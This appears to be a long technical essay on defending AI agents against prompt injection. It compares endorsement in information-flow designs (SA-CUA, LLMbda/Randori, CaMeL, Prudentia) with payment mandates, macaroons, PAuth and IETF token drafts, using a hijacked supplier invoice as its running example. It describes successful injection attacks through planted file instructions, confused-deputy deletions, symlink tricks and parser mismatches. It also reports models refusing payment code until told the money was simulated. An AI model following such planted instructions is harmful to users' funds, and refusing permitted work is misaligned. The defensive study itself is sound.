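SA-CUA shows its planner some text from untrusted pages without endorsing it. The text must fit one of 24 narrow patterns, which include prices, dates, ratings and reference numbers, and neighbouring pieces must not be able to combine into a sentence. These limits are meant to keep out instructions, but the planner treats what it can see as trusted, so a false price or date could still influence a purchase or a booking. *The LLMbda Calculus* accepts a similar risk when it endorses an email's category only because it belongs to a small fixed set.

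### Maintaining the trusted sources

Seip and colleagues assume that the user has listed trusted websites and email contacts, and they exclude attacks on those sources from their threat model. For their tests, they also decided in advance which local files to trust. A real user would have to make the same decisions and keep the lists up to date.

Some of these decisions have no good answer. Anyone can create a repository on GitHub, so GitHub does not meet the researchers' own standard for a trusted source. They trust it anyway, because often nothing else can confirm which repository provides a given function. An attacker whose repository reached the top of GitHub's search results might therefore influence the expectation used in the check.

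The developer must also give SA-CUA a table of the programs it may run and the meaning of their arguments, and write special code to find the buttons in some applications. The researchers built the endorsement routes with their test tasks in mind, and say they did not try to cover every possible task. The completion rates on those tasks are therefore probably higher than a new user would see on different ones.

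### Values that no trusted source knows

In one task on the UCM websites, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market, using "the correct account number for the recipient". The number appears only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent completes the task, but SA-CUA fails because it has nothing to compare the number with. Seip and colleagues consider such tasks impossible to complete safely under their threat model. They also give the example of a user who wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition, which the agent can check only in the seller's description.

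SA-CUA can still tell the user what the page contains, because its policy does not classify answers as consequential actions. Almost none of its correct answers on the UCM websites had been endorsed. It could also report a new supplier's account number without endorsement, and the user would have to judge whether to rely on it.

The researchers avoid asking the user to approve values during a task, because people who see many such requests start to approve them without looking. But someone still has to confirm a new supplier's account number independently before it enters the ledger, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the email. Until then, the agent has no expected value to check the invoice against.

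## Letting the planner or the user decide what to trust

The agent may have a reason to use a new supplier's account number even when no trusted source can confirm it. The user told the agent to pay the invoice in the email, and perhaps she meant it to pay whatever account the email gave. On this view, endorsement is a decision about what the user intended, so it belongs to whoever knows the task, which could be the planner that read her request or the user herself.

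A validator cannot decide what to trust, because the same file with the same label may deserve different treatment in different tasks. A user wants the agent to act on the account number in a file when asking it to pay the bill there, but not when asking for a summary.

### Endorsements in the plan

The LLMbda calculus, the small language for agent programs with its own endorse operation, lets the planner decide. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, used it to build a banking agent called Randori. The planner writes a program for the whole task before the agent reads any untrusted data, and this program may contain endorsements. For the invoice it might look like this:

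```
email   = read the supplier's latest invoice
account = quarantine("Return only the account number in: " + email)
payee   = endorse clean account
send 480 euros to payee
```

Here `clean` is the label for trusted data that anyone may read, and `quarantine` queries the quarantined model. The payment tool rejects any recipient without a trusted label, so the program would fail at the last line if the planner left out the endorsement.

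The planner has to write this program correctly without seeing the email. Most agents fix a faulty program by running it and reading the error message. But an error message may depend on untrusted data, and reading it would make the planner's conversation and every later program untrusted. Randori therefore has the planner test drafts on made-up data, where the file-reading tool returns a fixed placeholder and the payment tools do nothing. The planner then writes a final version to run on the real data. No outsider can influence the endorsements in this version, but the agent cannot revise it if the real data cause an error.

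### What the endorse rule does

With ℓ′ for the value's old label, pc for the label of the context and t for the target label in the program, the new label is

pc ⊔ ⟨I(t), C(ℓ′)⟩

The angle brackets join an integrity label and a confidentiality label into one label. The value takes its integrity from the target and keeps its old confidentiality. Combining the result with pc makes the value at least as untrusted, and at least as secret, as the context.

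In a trusted context, endorsing an untrusted account number makes it trusted. In an untrusted context, the integrity part of the result is

untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

so the endorsement raises nothing. An attacker therefore gains no trust by persuading a model to write code that contains `endorse`, because that code runs in an untrusted context.

Cecchetti and colleagues' type checker rejects an endorsement in an untrusted context before the program runs, whereas in LLMbda the endorsement runs but has no effect. LLMbda has no transparency condition, so it would endorse the payment reference that contains a copied login code. But the login code stays secret after the endorsement, and Randori's payment tool blocks any reference that the recipient is not allowed to read.

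### Why endorsing cannot leak secrets

Garby and colleagues prove that this protection for secrets holds in every LLMbda program, however many endorsements it contains. They consider two runs that differ only in their secrets, and an observer who can see all public data, trusted or not. A model's answers are partly random, so the observer sees each possible outcome with some probability. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give these probabilities for the two runs. The theorem states that some ω exists with

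μ₀ ≤ ω, μ₁ ≤ ω, and a total probability for ω of at most 1.

If both runs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing about the secrets. If a run sometimes fails to finish, the two can differ, but only by a limited amount. With d₀ and d₁ as the probabilities of not finishing,

½ Σ |μ₀ − μ₁| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

For example, if the program gets stuck in 4% of runs with one secret and 2% with the other, the difference is at most 3%. A run that stops at a failed policy check counts as unfinished, so refusals can still leak a little information.

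The theorem holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The Lean proof assistant has checked it, and the interpreter in the proof is the same one that runs the agent. The guarantee holds only if the developer has labelled the data sources correctly. It covers only secrets, not whether an endorsed value is correct.

### Two restrictions on endorsement

A plan can weaken the protection against untrusted code if it endorses something too early. If the plan endorses the full text of an email and then has a model write code based on it, the text counts as trusted, so the code runs in a trusted context. Any endorsement the attacker has gotten into the code then takes effect.

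Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper function, `robust_endorse`, that blocks such chains. It tags every value it endorses, and anything derived from that value inherits the tag. The wrapper stops the program if it receives a tagged value, and generated code may use only the wrapper, not the raw endorse operation. Despite its name, the function does less than robust endorsement as described so far, because it does not check the value against anything.

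Their other wrapper endorses only values from a short fixed list. If the supplier had two known accounts, A and B, it would do the following:

```
copy = endorse clean account
if copy is A or B then copy else account
```

The wrapper endorses a copy of `account` before testing it, and passes the copy on only if it is on the list. If the program tested `account` first, the branch would depend on untrusted data, and an endorsement inside it would have no effect. With n values on the list, one endorsement gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, as with FIDES's narrow answers. The program is not allowed to build the list while it runs, because an attacker might then be able to add to it.

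Neither wrapper has a formal guarantee yet, although the theorem about secrets still applies to programs that use them. The tag would not restrict Randori's plans, since they endorse each value only once. The fixed list would reject the endorsements Randori needs most, because an account number from an unfamiliar file would not be on it.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. They also reran CaMeL, which plans before reading data too, with its policy checks off and on. These are the results without an attacker:

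| Agent | Model | Completed, of 48 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 56–94% |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 55–95% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 43–87% |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 38–87% |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 31–78% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 43–90% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 49–92% |
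| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 11–64% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 11–64% |

The intervals show how much the scores might change with a different set of tasks. They are very wide because there are only 16 tasks, and even the intervals for Randori and CaMeL (with its checks enabled) overlap.

Randori scored lower without endorsement because three of the tasks tell the agent to read a file and then do something that requires trusted values, which is impossible without endorsement. Those tasks account for 9 of the 48 runs, and Randori's score fell by 6 runs with Qwen and 5 with MiMo. The loss was below 9 partly because two of the three tasks are hard even with endorsement.

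With MiMo, endorsement accounts for five of the 13 runs by which Randori leads CaMeL. Randori completed 26 runs without endorsement and 31 with it, while CaMeL completed 18 with its checks on. Part of the remaining gap may come from Randori's looser policies. For example, its tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

In Randori's 1,296 runs under attack with endorsement available, two attacks succeeded. About two-thirds of the task-attack pairs needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so they provide little evidence about endorsement. Even if every attack failed in the other 47 pairs, the true resistance rate for such pairs could be as low as 92.4%.

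### When the planner trusts too much

Both successful attacks came from the same pair of task and attack, which succeeded in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Garby and colleagues report that the agent blocks this attack when the planner cannot endorse anything.

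They regard such an endorsement as legitimate because the user delegated the decision. When she asked the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, she authorised it to trust the file's contents. This reasonably explains why the planner endorsed the value, but she was trusting whoever she thought had written the file. In the invoice example, too, the planner cannot tell from the request alone whether the supplier or an intruder wrote the account number.

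A planner may also endorse more than the task needs. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the basic calculus does not prevent this, and they suggest analysing plans before they run. In the CaMeL reruns, when the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file specified. With the policy checks off, this let an attack succeed twice.

Randori's planner may also have been less careful than one that handles real money, because its system prompt describes the setting as simulated, with no real money involved. The prompt includes this assurance because models often refused to write payment code without it.

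An explicit endorse operation at least lets a reviewer see the decision to trust a value. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into text in CaMeL's interpreter made the value trusted, although no one had written an endorsement.

### What the user has to see

The user may have information that the planner cannot get, such as whether she has spoken to the supplier about a change of bank. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES whose planner can ask the user to endorse the content of a hidden variable before opening it. If she agrees, the content becomes trusted and the planner can read it without making its own context untrusted.

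If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each needs a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But that endorsement covers everything in the email, including any planted instruction she failed to notice. For the invoice, it would be safer to ask her about the account number alone.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lower the secrecy of data in the same way. They argue that whether private information should be released depends on the situation, so the user should approve each tool call instead. The same argument applies to trusting an account number, which might be fine to use for a 5-euro refund but need confirming by phone before a 480-euro payment.

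The user can consent to the exact payment only if she sees the full account number, the amount and the payee. She also needs to know that the number came from an email and whether it differs from the one on file. Ordinary code should produce this display, because a model that has read the email could mislabel the attacker's account as the supplier's usual one. The software must then pay the account it displayed.

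In Prudentia, code decides when a policy requires the user's approval, so an attacker cannot suppress the approval request by persuading a model. Kolluri and colleagues warn that the attacker might still manipulate the information in the request. They suggest showing the user the labels and the origin of the data, but leave how to display this to future work.

### Confirmation fatigue and the number of requests

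Kolluri and colleagues use the term "confirmation fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them. They cite two works on it, from 2011 and 2016, which predate today's agents. Their own experiments had no human participants, so they did not measure it. Fatigue is a plausible reason to ask less often, but the paper offers only weak evidence about how quickly an agent's users would stop paying attention.

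What they did measure is how often an agent would have to ask. They describe autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval, and use two figures to quantify it. The approval load is the total number of policy-breaking calls in all successfully completed tasks. The other figure, for n tasks, is

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n

so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking at all. These are the results for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

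| Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

(Prudentia's load is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.) With o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

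On WASP, where the agent comments or votes on web pages, a plain agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia needed none, because it never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

Label checks clearly reduce the number of questions the agent asks in these tests, but the figures are weaker evidence about whether it asks the right ones. Kolluri and colleagues use Costa and colleagues' looser payment policy, which ignores the label on the account number. Prudentia could therefore pay the emailed invoice without asking, and the payment would count towards its autonomy. A stricter policy would require more approvals, but the extra question would be about the account number, the detail an attacker is most likely to change.

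The experiments also assume that the user approves every legitimate action and stops every consequential call that results from an attack. They do not test whether a person would notice a wrong account number.

### Signing an exact payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, can require the user to sign the exact transaction the agent will carry out. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

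The signed documents are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that process it. (Descriptions of the first version, such as IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, use the terms "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats an agent that uses a language model as a potential attacker. The user therefore approves the payment on a trusted surface, a screen that must run without any language model. For a 480-euro invoice, the process would work like this:

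1. The supplier's system sends the agent a checkout for 480 euros, signed with the supplier's key.
2. The agent drafts a payment mandate that contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and a digest of the signed checkout.
3. The trusted surface displays the contents of the mandates.
4. The user confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
5. The company that holds her payment details verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
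6. The supplier and its payment processor check that the mandates belong to this checkout before they take the money.

If anyone changes the payee or the amount after step 4, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails. The supplier's signature also protects the checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 can work with, requires the checkout mandate to include that signature, so the user's approval covers it. UCP also requires the data to be in a standard form before anyone signs them, because a harmless formatting difference could otherwise change the digest.

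### The supplier's invoice under AP2

An intruder in the supplier's mailbox could not sign a checkout as the supplier, because he does not have its key, but he could send one in his own name or that of a company with a similar name. The user might mistake this payee for the supplier, and if she approved the checkout, the mandate would be valid. The signature ensures that the payment matches what she approved, but she still has to recognise the right payee.

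The mandate would not show her an account number. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists an identifier, a name and an optional website for the payee. That is enough for card payments, which the first version supports, because the agent doesn't need the merchant's bank details. Bank transfers are on the roadmap. If a mandate for a transfer still left out the account number, another component would have to add it after the user signed, and could add the wrong one. Zheng and Yang describe the same weakness with merchant nicknames.

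The user's approval can also be indirect, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to run the trusted surface and sign with its own key. Everyone else then relies on that company to have obtained her consent.

A supplier that emails its invoices would first have to start issuing signed checkouts. AP2 is still a pre-release version, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in card payments generally, merchants, card issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

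The new version of AP2 also lets an agent pay while the user is away. She signs conditions in advance, such as the permitted payees, a range for the amount and an expiry time. The agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and the companies involved check them against her conditions. Suppose she permits payments of up to 500 euros to this supplier until Friday. A dishonest supplier could charge her 500 euros instead of 480, but the agent could not use that permission to pay anyone else.

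## Grants bound to one value or one transformation

A user who signs payment conditions in advance limits what her agent can do, whatever the agent reads later. Chinaei suggested limiting endorsement in a similar way, by tying each upgrade of trust to a specific value or transformation. He took the idea from macaroons, access tokens for web services that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed (*Macaroons*, 2014).

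A macaroon is a bearer token, like the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website, so anyone who has a copy can use it. Unlike an ordinary cookie, it can contain caveats, which are conditions that narrow what the token authorises, such as "only until 3 p.m." or "only for reading".

### How a macaroon works

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Only someone who has the key can compute the string for a new message, and nobody can work out the key from strings they have seen.

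The service that guards a resource chooses a random root key K and keeps it secret. It creates a macaroon with an identifier, id, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each caveat cᵢ then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in plain text and only the last signature. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a service that stores numbered blocks of data (signatures shortened):

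| Contents of the macaroon | Signature | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 90…fc | Any operation on any block |
| Identifier, "blocks 100 to 500" | f5…30 | Any operation on those blocks |
| Identifier, "blocks 100 to 500", "read only" | 0a…9f | Reading those blocks |

When the service receives a request with a macaroon, it does the following:

1. It uses the identifier to find the root key.
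2. It recomputes the chain of signatures from the identifier and the caveats.
3. It compares the result with the signature in the macaroon.
4. It checks every caveat against the actual request, and refuses the request if any caveat is false.

Someone who has the second macaroon can make the third without contacting the service, because f5…30 is the key for the next step. But someone who receives only the third cannot recover the second, because he cannot work out f5…30 from 0a…9f. If he deletes the words "read only", the service will compute f5…30, find 0a…9f in the macaroon instead, and reject it.

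A caveat on a macaroon restricts only holders who never had the broader version. An agent that adds a caveat to its own macaroon can keep a copy of the original and use that instead. To restrict an agent, a trusted component has to add the caveats before the agent receives the macaroon.

The service cannot let outsiders verify its macaroons, because verification requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can also create macaroons with any caveats. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but take longer to compute. On the researchers' server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature took 458 microseconds. Both are fast enough to create a new grant for every payment an agent makes.

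### Requiring proof from a separate checker

Some conditions are beyond what the service can check itself. A company might want its accounts department to phone a new supplier before the first payment, for instance. Macaroons handle this with a third-party caveat, which the holder can satisfy only with a proof from someone else. For the phone call, it might work like this:

1. The component that creates the grant picks a random key R and puts two encrypted copies of it in a caveat. The first copy comes with the condition "accounts has confirmed the bank details by phone", and only the accounts system can decrypt it. The second copy uses the macaroon's current signature as its encryption key, so the payment service can recover R when it recomputes the chain.
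2. The agent sends the first copy to the accounts system.
3. The accounts system decrypts it and checks whether someone has made the call. If so, it creates a second macaroon with R as the root key. This is the discharge, and it may have caveats of its own, such as an expiry time five minutes away.
4. The agent ties the discharge to the original macaroon, for example by hashing their signatures together, and presents both. Without this step, another service that received the discharge might reuse it.
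5. The payment service recovers R and uses it to verify the discharge.

The agent never learns R, so it cannot forge the discharge. The payment service doesn't need a direct connection to the accounts system, but whoever adds the caveat has to trust that system.

### Why caveats cannot raise trust

If Auth(M) is the set of requests that a macaroon M authorises, adding a caveat c gives

Auth(M + c) = Auth(M) ∩ { r : request r satisfies c }

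The new set can never be larger than the old one. If M does not authorise a payment to a given account, no caveat can authorise it.

A caveat adds a condition that the service receiving the macaroon must check. It doesn't certify that the condition is met, though its wording may suggest that it does. Suppose an agent under an attacker's control adds the caveat "the account number is genuine" to its macaroon. The payment service must then check that the number is genuine, and must refuse the payment if it has no way to do so.

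Trust therefore rises earlier, when the endorser creates, or mints, the grant. The account number in the supplier's email is untrusted at first. If the endorser finds the number in the supplier ledger, it mints a grant that lets the payment service accept the number. A macaroon can thus supply the limits that Chinaei asked for, because its caveats keep the approval from applying to other payments or uses, where the number remains untrusted.

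### A grant for the 480-euro payment

The following design for the invoice is only an illustration. Assume that all the company's payments go through one gateway, and that the endorser and the gateway share the root key K and a second key D. Once the endorser has matched the supplier's account number with the ledger, it gives the agent a macaroon with these contents:

```
identifier  grant 81c4
action      pay an invoice
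account     HMAC(D, "DE89370400440532013000")
amount      480.00 EUR
sink        company payment gateway
expires     15:00 today
nonce       b7e2
```

The last six lines are caveats. The agent sends this grant to the gateway with a payment request that contains the full account number, the amount and the nonce. The gateway removes any spaces from the account number, computes the number's digest with D and compares it with the digest in the grant.

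The endorser puts a digest of the account number in the grant because grants end up in logs, where a plain-text number could be read. The digest isn't needed to prevent changes, since the macaroon's signature already does that. The digest must be keyed because account numbers are easy to guess. If someone knows the bank, a German IBAN has only ten digits left to guess, and a computer that tries a billion unkeyed digests a second would get through every possibility in ten seconds.

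The gateway's checks catch these changes:

| What changes | What the gateway finds |
|---|---|
| The request names the intruder's account | The digest does not match |
| The request is for 4,800 euros | The amount does not match |
| The agent uses the grant to edit the supplier's record | The action does not match |
| The request goes to a second gateway with the same keys | The sink does not match |
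| The request arrives at 15:01 | The grant has expired |
| The agent deletes the caveat about the amount | The recomputed signature differs |
| The agent changes the caveat to 4,800 euros | The recomputed signature differs |
| The agent sends the original request twice | Every check passes both times |

The last row shows a problem with any token of this kind. The second request is identical to the first, so a gateway that checks only the grant and the request must return the same result for both. To pay only once, the gateway needs a ledger of the nonces it has accepted, like the one in CXI, and it has to record the nonce before it pays. It can delete the entry after 15:00 because the grant has expired by then.

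The ledger prevents a grant from being used twice, but it doesn't stop the endorser from minting two grants for the same invoice. If the supplier's email arrives twice, a poorly designed endorser might mint two grants with different nonces, and the gateway would accept both. The endorser should therefore mint at most one payment grant per user request. It can't rely on the invoice number to detect duplicates, because an attacker could change that number.

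### Approving a procedure instead of a value

A company that pays hundreds of invoices a month might prefer not to mint a separate grant for each account number. A grant bound to a transformation would cover any output of an approved function:

```
function  supplier_account, version 3
input     the supplier named in the user's request
sink      the account field of the payment gateway
```

The function takes a supplier's name and returns the account number in the ledger. A reviewer certifies it once, as Clark and Wilson required. The grant has to specify a version of the function, preferably with a digest of the code. Otherwise it would also cover later versions, such as one that allows partial matches on names. Even a digest covers only the code, so if someone changes the account number in the ledger, the approved function will return the new number.

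A grant for one value leaves an attacker nothing to choose, but a grant for a function may leave him the input. If he can supply any input in a set X, he can obtain any value in

{ f(x) : x ∈ X }

Suppose the agent took the supplier's name from the email rather than the user's request. An attacker could write that payment should now go to a "parent company" and name another supplier in the ledger. The function would return that supplier's genuine account number, and the grant would cover it. With 300 suppliers in the ledger, the attacker could choose among 300 accounts, which gives him about 8.2 bits of influence. He couldn't send the money to an arbitrary account, but he might be one of the 300 suppliers himself. The "input" line in the grant would prevent this if the gateway can enforce it.

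Some functions should never get such a grant. A function that removes the spaces from an IBAN may be correct, but an attacker can make it return any account number by supplying that number. A reviewer therefore has to consider which outputs an attacker could produce, as well as whether the code is correct.

A gateway that receives an account number must also verify that the number came from the approved function, because the agent could have supplied it directly. The gateway can run the function again or require a signed statement of the function's input and output.

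### Values that come with their history

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses signed statements of this kind in a design called PAuth. PAuth is meant to fix a weakness in OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account at another company. OAuth grants permission for an operator, such as "transfer money", rather than a specific operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An agent with permission to transfer money can therefore send any amount to anyone. Finer permissions don't solve this, because the right values are often unknown until the agent has done part of the work.

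Their example is the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". PAuth handles it as follows:

1. Chase receives the user's task and has a language model translate it into the call that Chase should expect: a transfer from the user to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`. This is Chase's "natural-language slice" of the task.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record that this value is the result of `Citi.getBalance(user)`.
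3. The agent requests a transfer of $100 and passes on the envelope.
4. Chase verifies Citi's signature and works out that a quarter of $400 is $100, so it makes the payment.

If the agent requests $101, or $100 for another recipient, Chase asks the user for approval. The agent cannot alter the envelope, and it cannot substitute a different balance because the slice specifies where the number must come from.

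The envelope is close to a grant for a transformation, with the input fixed by the user's task. It spares the user from approving intermediate results. Of the 100 ordinary tasks that Sharma and colleagues tested, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without extra approvals and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, swapped a tool or skipped a condition. Ordinary code compares each call with the slice, so these results mostly show that the language models had translated the tasks correctly. The researchers assume that tasks are unambiguous and that the user reviews each one before submitting it. They expect more translation errors on harder tasks, but think most would lead to an unnecessary question for the user instead of a wrong payment.

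PAuth also assumes that each server reports accurately on data for which it is the authority. Citi is the authority on the user's Citi balance, but no server is the authority on the invoice. If the bank's slice took the account number from the supplier's email, the bank could pay an intruder even if the mail server's envelope was accurate. The slice would therefore have to take the number from the company's ledger.

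### A release that leaves the labels alone

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-running agents that can write their own tools. When such an agent wants to send sensitive data to a destination that lacks clearance for it, a person may be able to approve a one-time release of that exact data. The approval is tied to the process that asked, the destination, the payload, the versions and labels of its sources, and the limits set for the task. If any of these changes before the data is sent, the approval no longer applies.

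The runtime uses up the release when it sends the data, and the sources keep their labels. The agent needs a new release to send the same file again. Ordinary declassification would instead lower the file's label for every later step.

Agent libOS has no equivalent for endorsement. It checks separately whether the data are trustworthy enough for the operation, and Zhang states that a release cannot endorse low-integrity data. If the payment tool required trusted input, a user could release her own bank details to the supplier, but no release would let the agent send money to the account number in the email. A developer could build an endorser on the same pattern, so that an approval covers one payment and the account number keeps its untrusted label.

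Zhang also addresses a problem with any single-use grant. Suppose the payment gateway records the nonce, sends the payment to the bank, and crashes before the bank replies. When it restarts, the ledger shows that the grant is spent, but not whether the bank made the payment. Agent libOS marks such an action as unknown. It may ask the outside service for a receipt, if the service supports that, but it does not simply resend the action. This is the safer default for a payment, although a person may have to sort out the result.

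Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals across 33 test tasks. The tests used one configuration of the runtime, and the results are not an estimate of how often it would fail in general use.

### Two Internet-Drafts

Two proposals would make grants of this kind work between companies. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Both drafts are individual submissions, so neither is a standard or has the IETF's endorsement.

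Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the argument values it may use. A constraint can require an exact value, a number within a range or a choice from a list. In the draft's example, the first token lets an agent read two quarterly reports and use a search tool. The agent derives a second token for another agent, which may read only the first report and may not search. As with macaroons, the agent can derive the token without contacting the issuer, and the new token can't be broader than the old one. The current draft is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December.

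These tokens use public-key signatures, so a company can verify them without being able to create them. Unlike a bearer token, each one names its holder's public key, and the holder must sign the tool name and the exact arguments with the matching private key to use it.

On the IETF's OAuth mailing list (2026), Neil Madden pointed out that Niyikiza's design loses a useful property of macaroons. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous signature, so the recipient cannot go back to the broader version. In Niyikiza's design, the broader token remains valid and is sent with the narrower one. Niyikiza replied that this is deliberate, because a coordinating agent often has to create several narrow tokens while keeping its own authority, and that the broader token is useless without its holder's private key. But an attacker who steals that key has the token's full authority until the token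 expires or someone revokes it.

For actions that cannot be undone, the draft requires the verifier to keep a record of the signed requests it has accepted. This stops an eavesdropper from resending a captured request. It would not stop the agent from signing a new request with the same token, and the draft explicitly sets no limit on how many times an agent can make a permitted call. An agent with a token for a 480-euro payment to the supplier could therefore make that payment twice, unless the gateway also keeps a ledger for the grant.

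Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, ties each token to a single action. The third revision appeared in July 2026 with the intended status "Experimental" and expires on 20 January 2027. Before an agent acts, it declares the tool, the parameters and the target. The token contains a digest of this declaration:

digest = SHA-256(fixed prefix, declaration in standard form)

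The verifier recomputes the digest from the actual call and rejects the call if the two digests differ. It also rejects any token it has seen before, and tokens should expire within seconds.

Most of the risk comes from how the standard form is produced. Suppose a payment request contains two fields called "account". If the software that creates the token reads the first and the payment tool reads the second, a valid token could send the money to an account that nobody approved. Coetzee calls such a mismatch a full authorisation bypass and ranks it as the most likely serious risk. The draft therefore rejects duplicate fields, requires amounts of money to be written as text, and has both sides use the same code to produce the standard form.

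The protection also depends on when the agent declares its action. If it has already read the intruder's email, it may declare a payment to the intruder, and the token will bind exactly that payment. Coetzee leaves the question of whether a declared action is wise to a separate policy.

A third draft, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), has a similar name but a different purpose. It describes a way to carry a user's identity and permissions through a series of internal services. Unlike the two individual drafts, it is an official work item of the IETF's OAuth group.

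The designs differ in what they fix in advance and how they deal with repeated use:

| Grant | What it fixes | What limits repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon for the invoice | Action, account, amount, sink, expiry | The gateway's ledger of nonces |
| PAuth envelope | A value and the computation that produced it | Permission ends with the user's task |
| Agent libOS release | Process, payload, sources, labels, destination, task limits | The runtime uses up the release |
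| Attenuating token | Tools, argument values, holder's key | A record of signed requests, but the holder can sign more |
| Transaction-bound token | Tool, parameters, target | The verifier's record of used tokens |

### Valid tokens in the wrong hands

An agent with a valid grant can still do harm if the grant covers more than the task needs. Leong (2026) tested this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* with agents that could delete files. The attacker could write records into an agent's memory but had no signing keys. A monitor outside the model checked each record before it reached the model, and checked the agent's token before any deletion.

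In 750 of the 1,350 sandbox trials, the monitor received a record that was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and it rejected all of them. No trial removed a file outside a token's scope, but the total makes this result look better supported than it is, because those 750 trials ended before any model was called. The 83 attempts to delete something outside the scope are a better measure. In 34 of them, the path looked permitted but led elsewhere through a symbolic link, so a simple comparison of path names would have allowed the deletion.

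Leong describes the trials as a test of whether the checks work as written, not an estimate of how well they would withstand an attacker who adapts to them. The checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer each time, so running many similar trials adds little. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one flaw in the code, which Leong then fixed.

The monitor offered much less protection against a deputy, a component that held a valid token. In 31 of 42 trials, the deputy induced deletions of files within the token's scope. The monitor allowed these deletions because the token permitted them, and it had no way to check whether anyone wanted them.

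Leong has already made substantial corrections to the paper these figures come from. In the version of 20 October 2026, Leong withdraws earlier statements that vendors had been notified and that the code, data and prompts were public. No vendor had been notified, and the new version includes no code or data, so other researchers cannot rerun the trials. Leong also narrows the claims about the monitor and warns readers not to cite the first version for its headline results. One of those results was that agents deleted protected files in 1.21% of trials with varied prompts, but two other ways of scoring the same trials give 12.9% and 20.2%. The sandbox results are plausible because they follow from how the checks work, but so far Leong's account is the only source for them.

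The deputy trials are related to the confused deputy problem, a long-known weakness. In its classic form, someone without authority gets a program that has it to act on a target they choose. Niyikiza addresses this by making the target part of the token, so the agent has no general authority for an attacker to redirect. If a token covers several targets, though, an attacker can still choose among them. For example, a token to pay any supplier in the ledger up to 500 euros would let an attacker choose which supplier gets paid. With the grant for the 480-euro invoice, the attacker can choose only whether the payment goes through and, if it does, at what time before 15:00.

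A narrow grant moves the problem to the endorser, which must have the authority to issue grants for many accounts. The endorser acts on a number from an email that an attacker may have written, so it can become a confused deputy too.

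## How a correct-looking check is manipulated

An endorser can become a confused deputy even when its code does everything the developer intended. It may still let the intruder's account number through because something outside the code differs from what the developer assumed. For example, the payment tool may read the number differently than the endorser does, or the supplier's record may change after the check.

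### When the validator and the sink read a value differently

The payment request with two "account" fields, which Coetzee's draft rejects, is one example of a problem that can arise whenever the validator and the sink parse the same text separately.

Let v(s) be what the validator reads in a string s, and w(s) what the sink reads. The endorser checks v(s) but the sink acts on w(s), so the approval is reliable only if

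v(s) = w(s)

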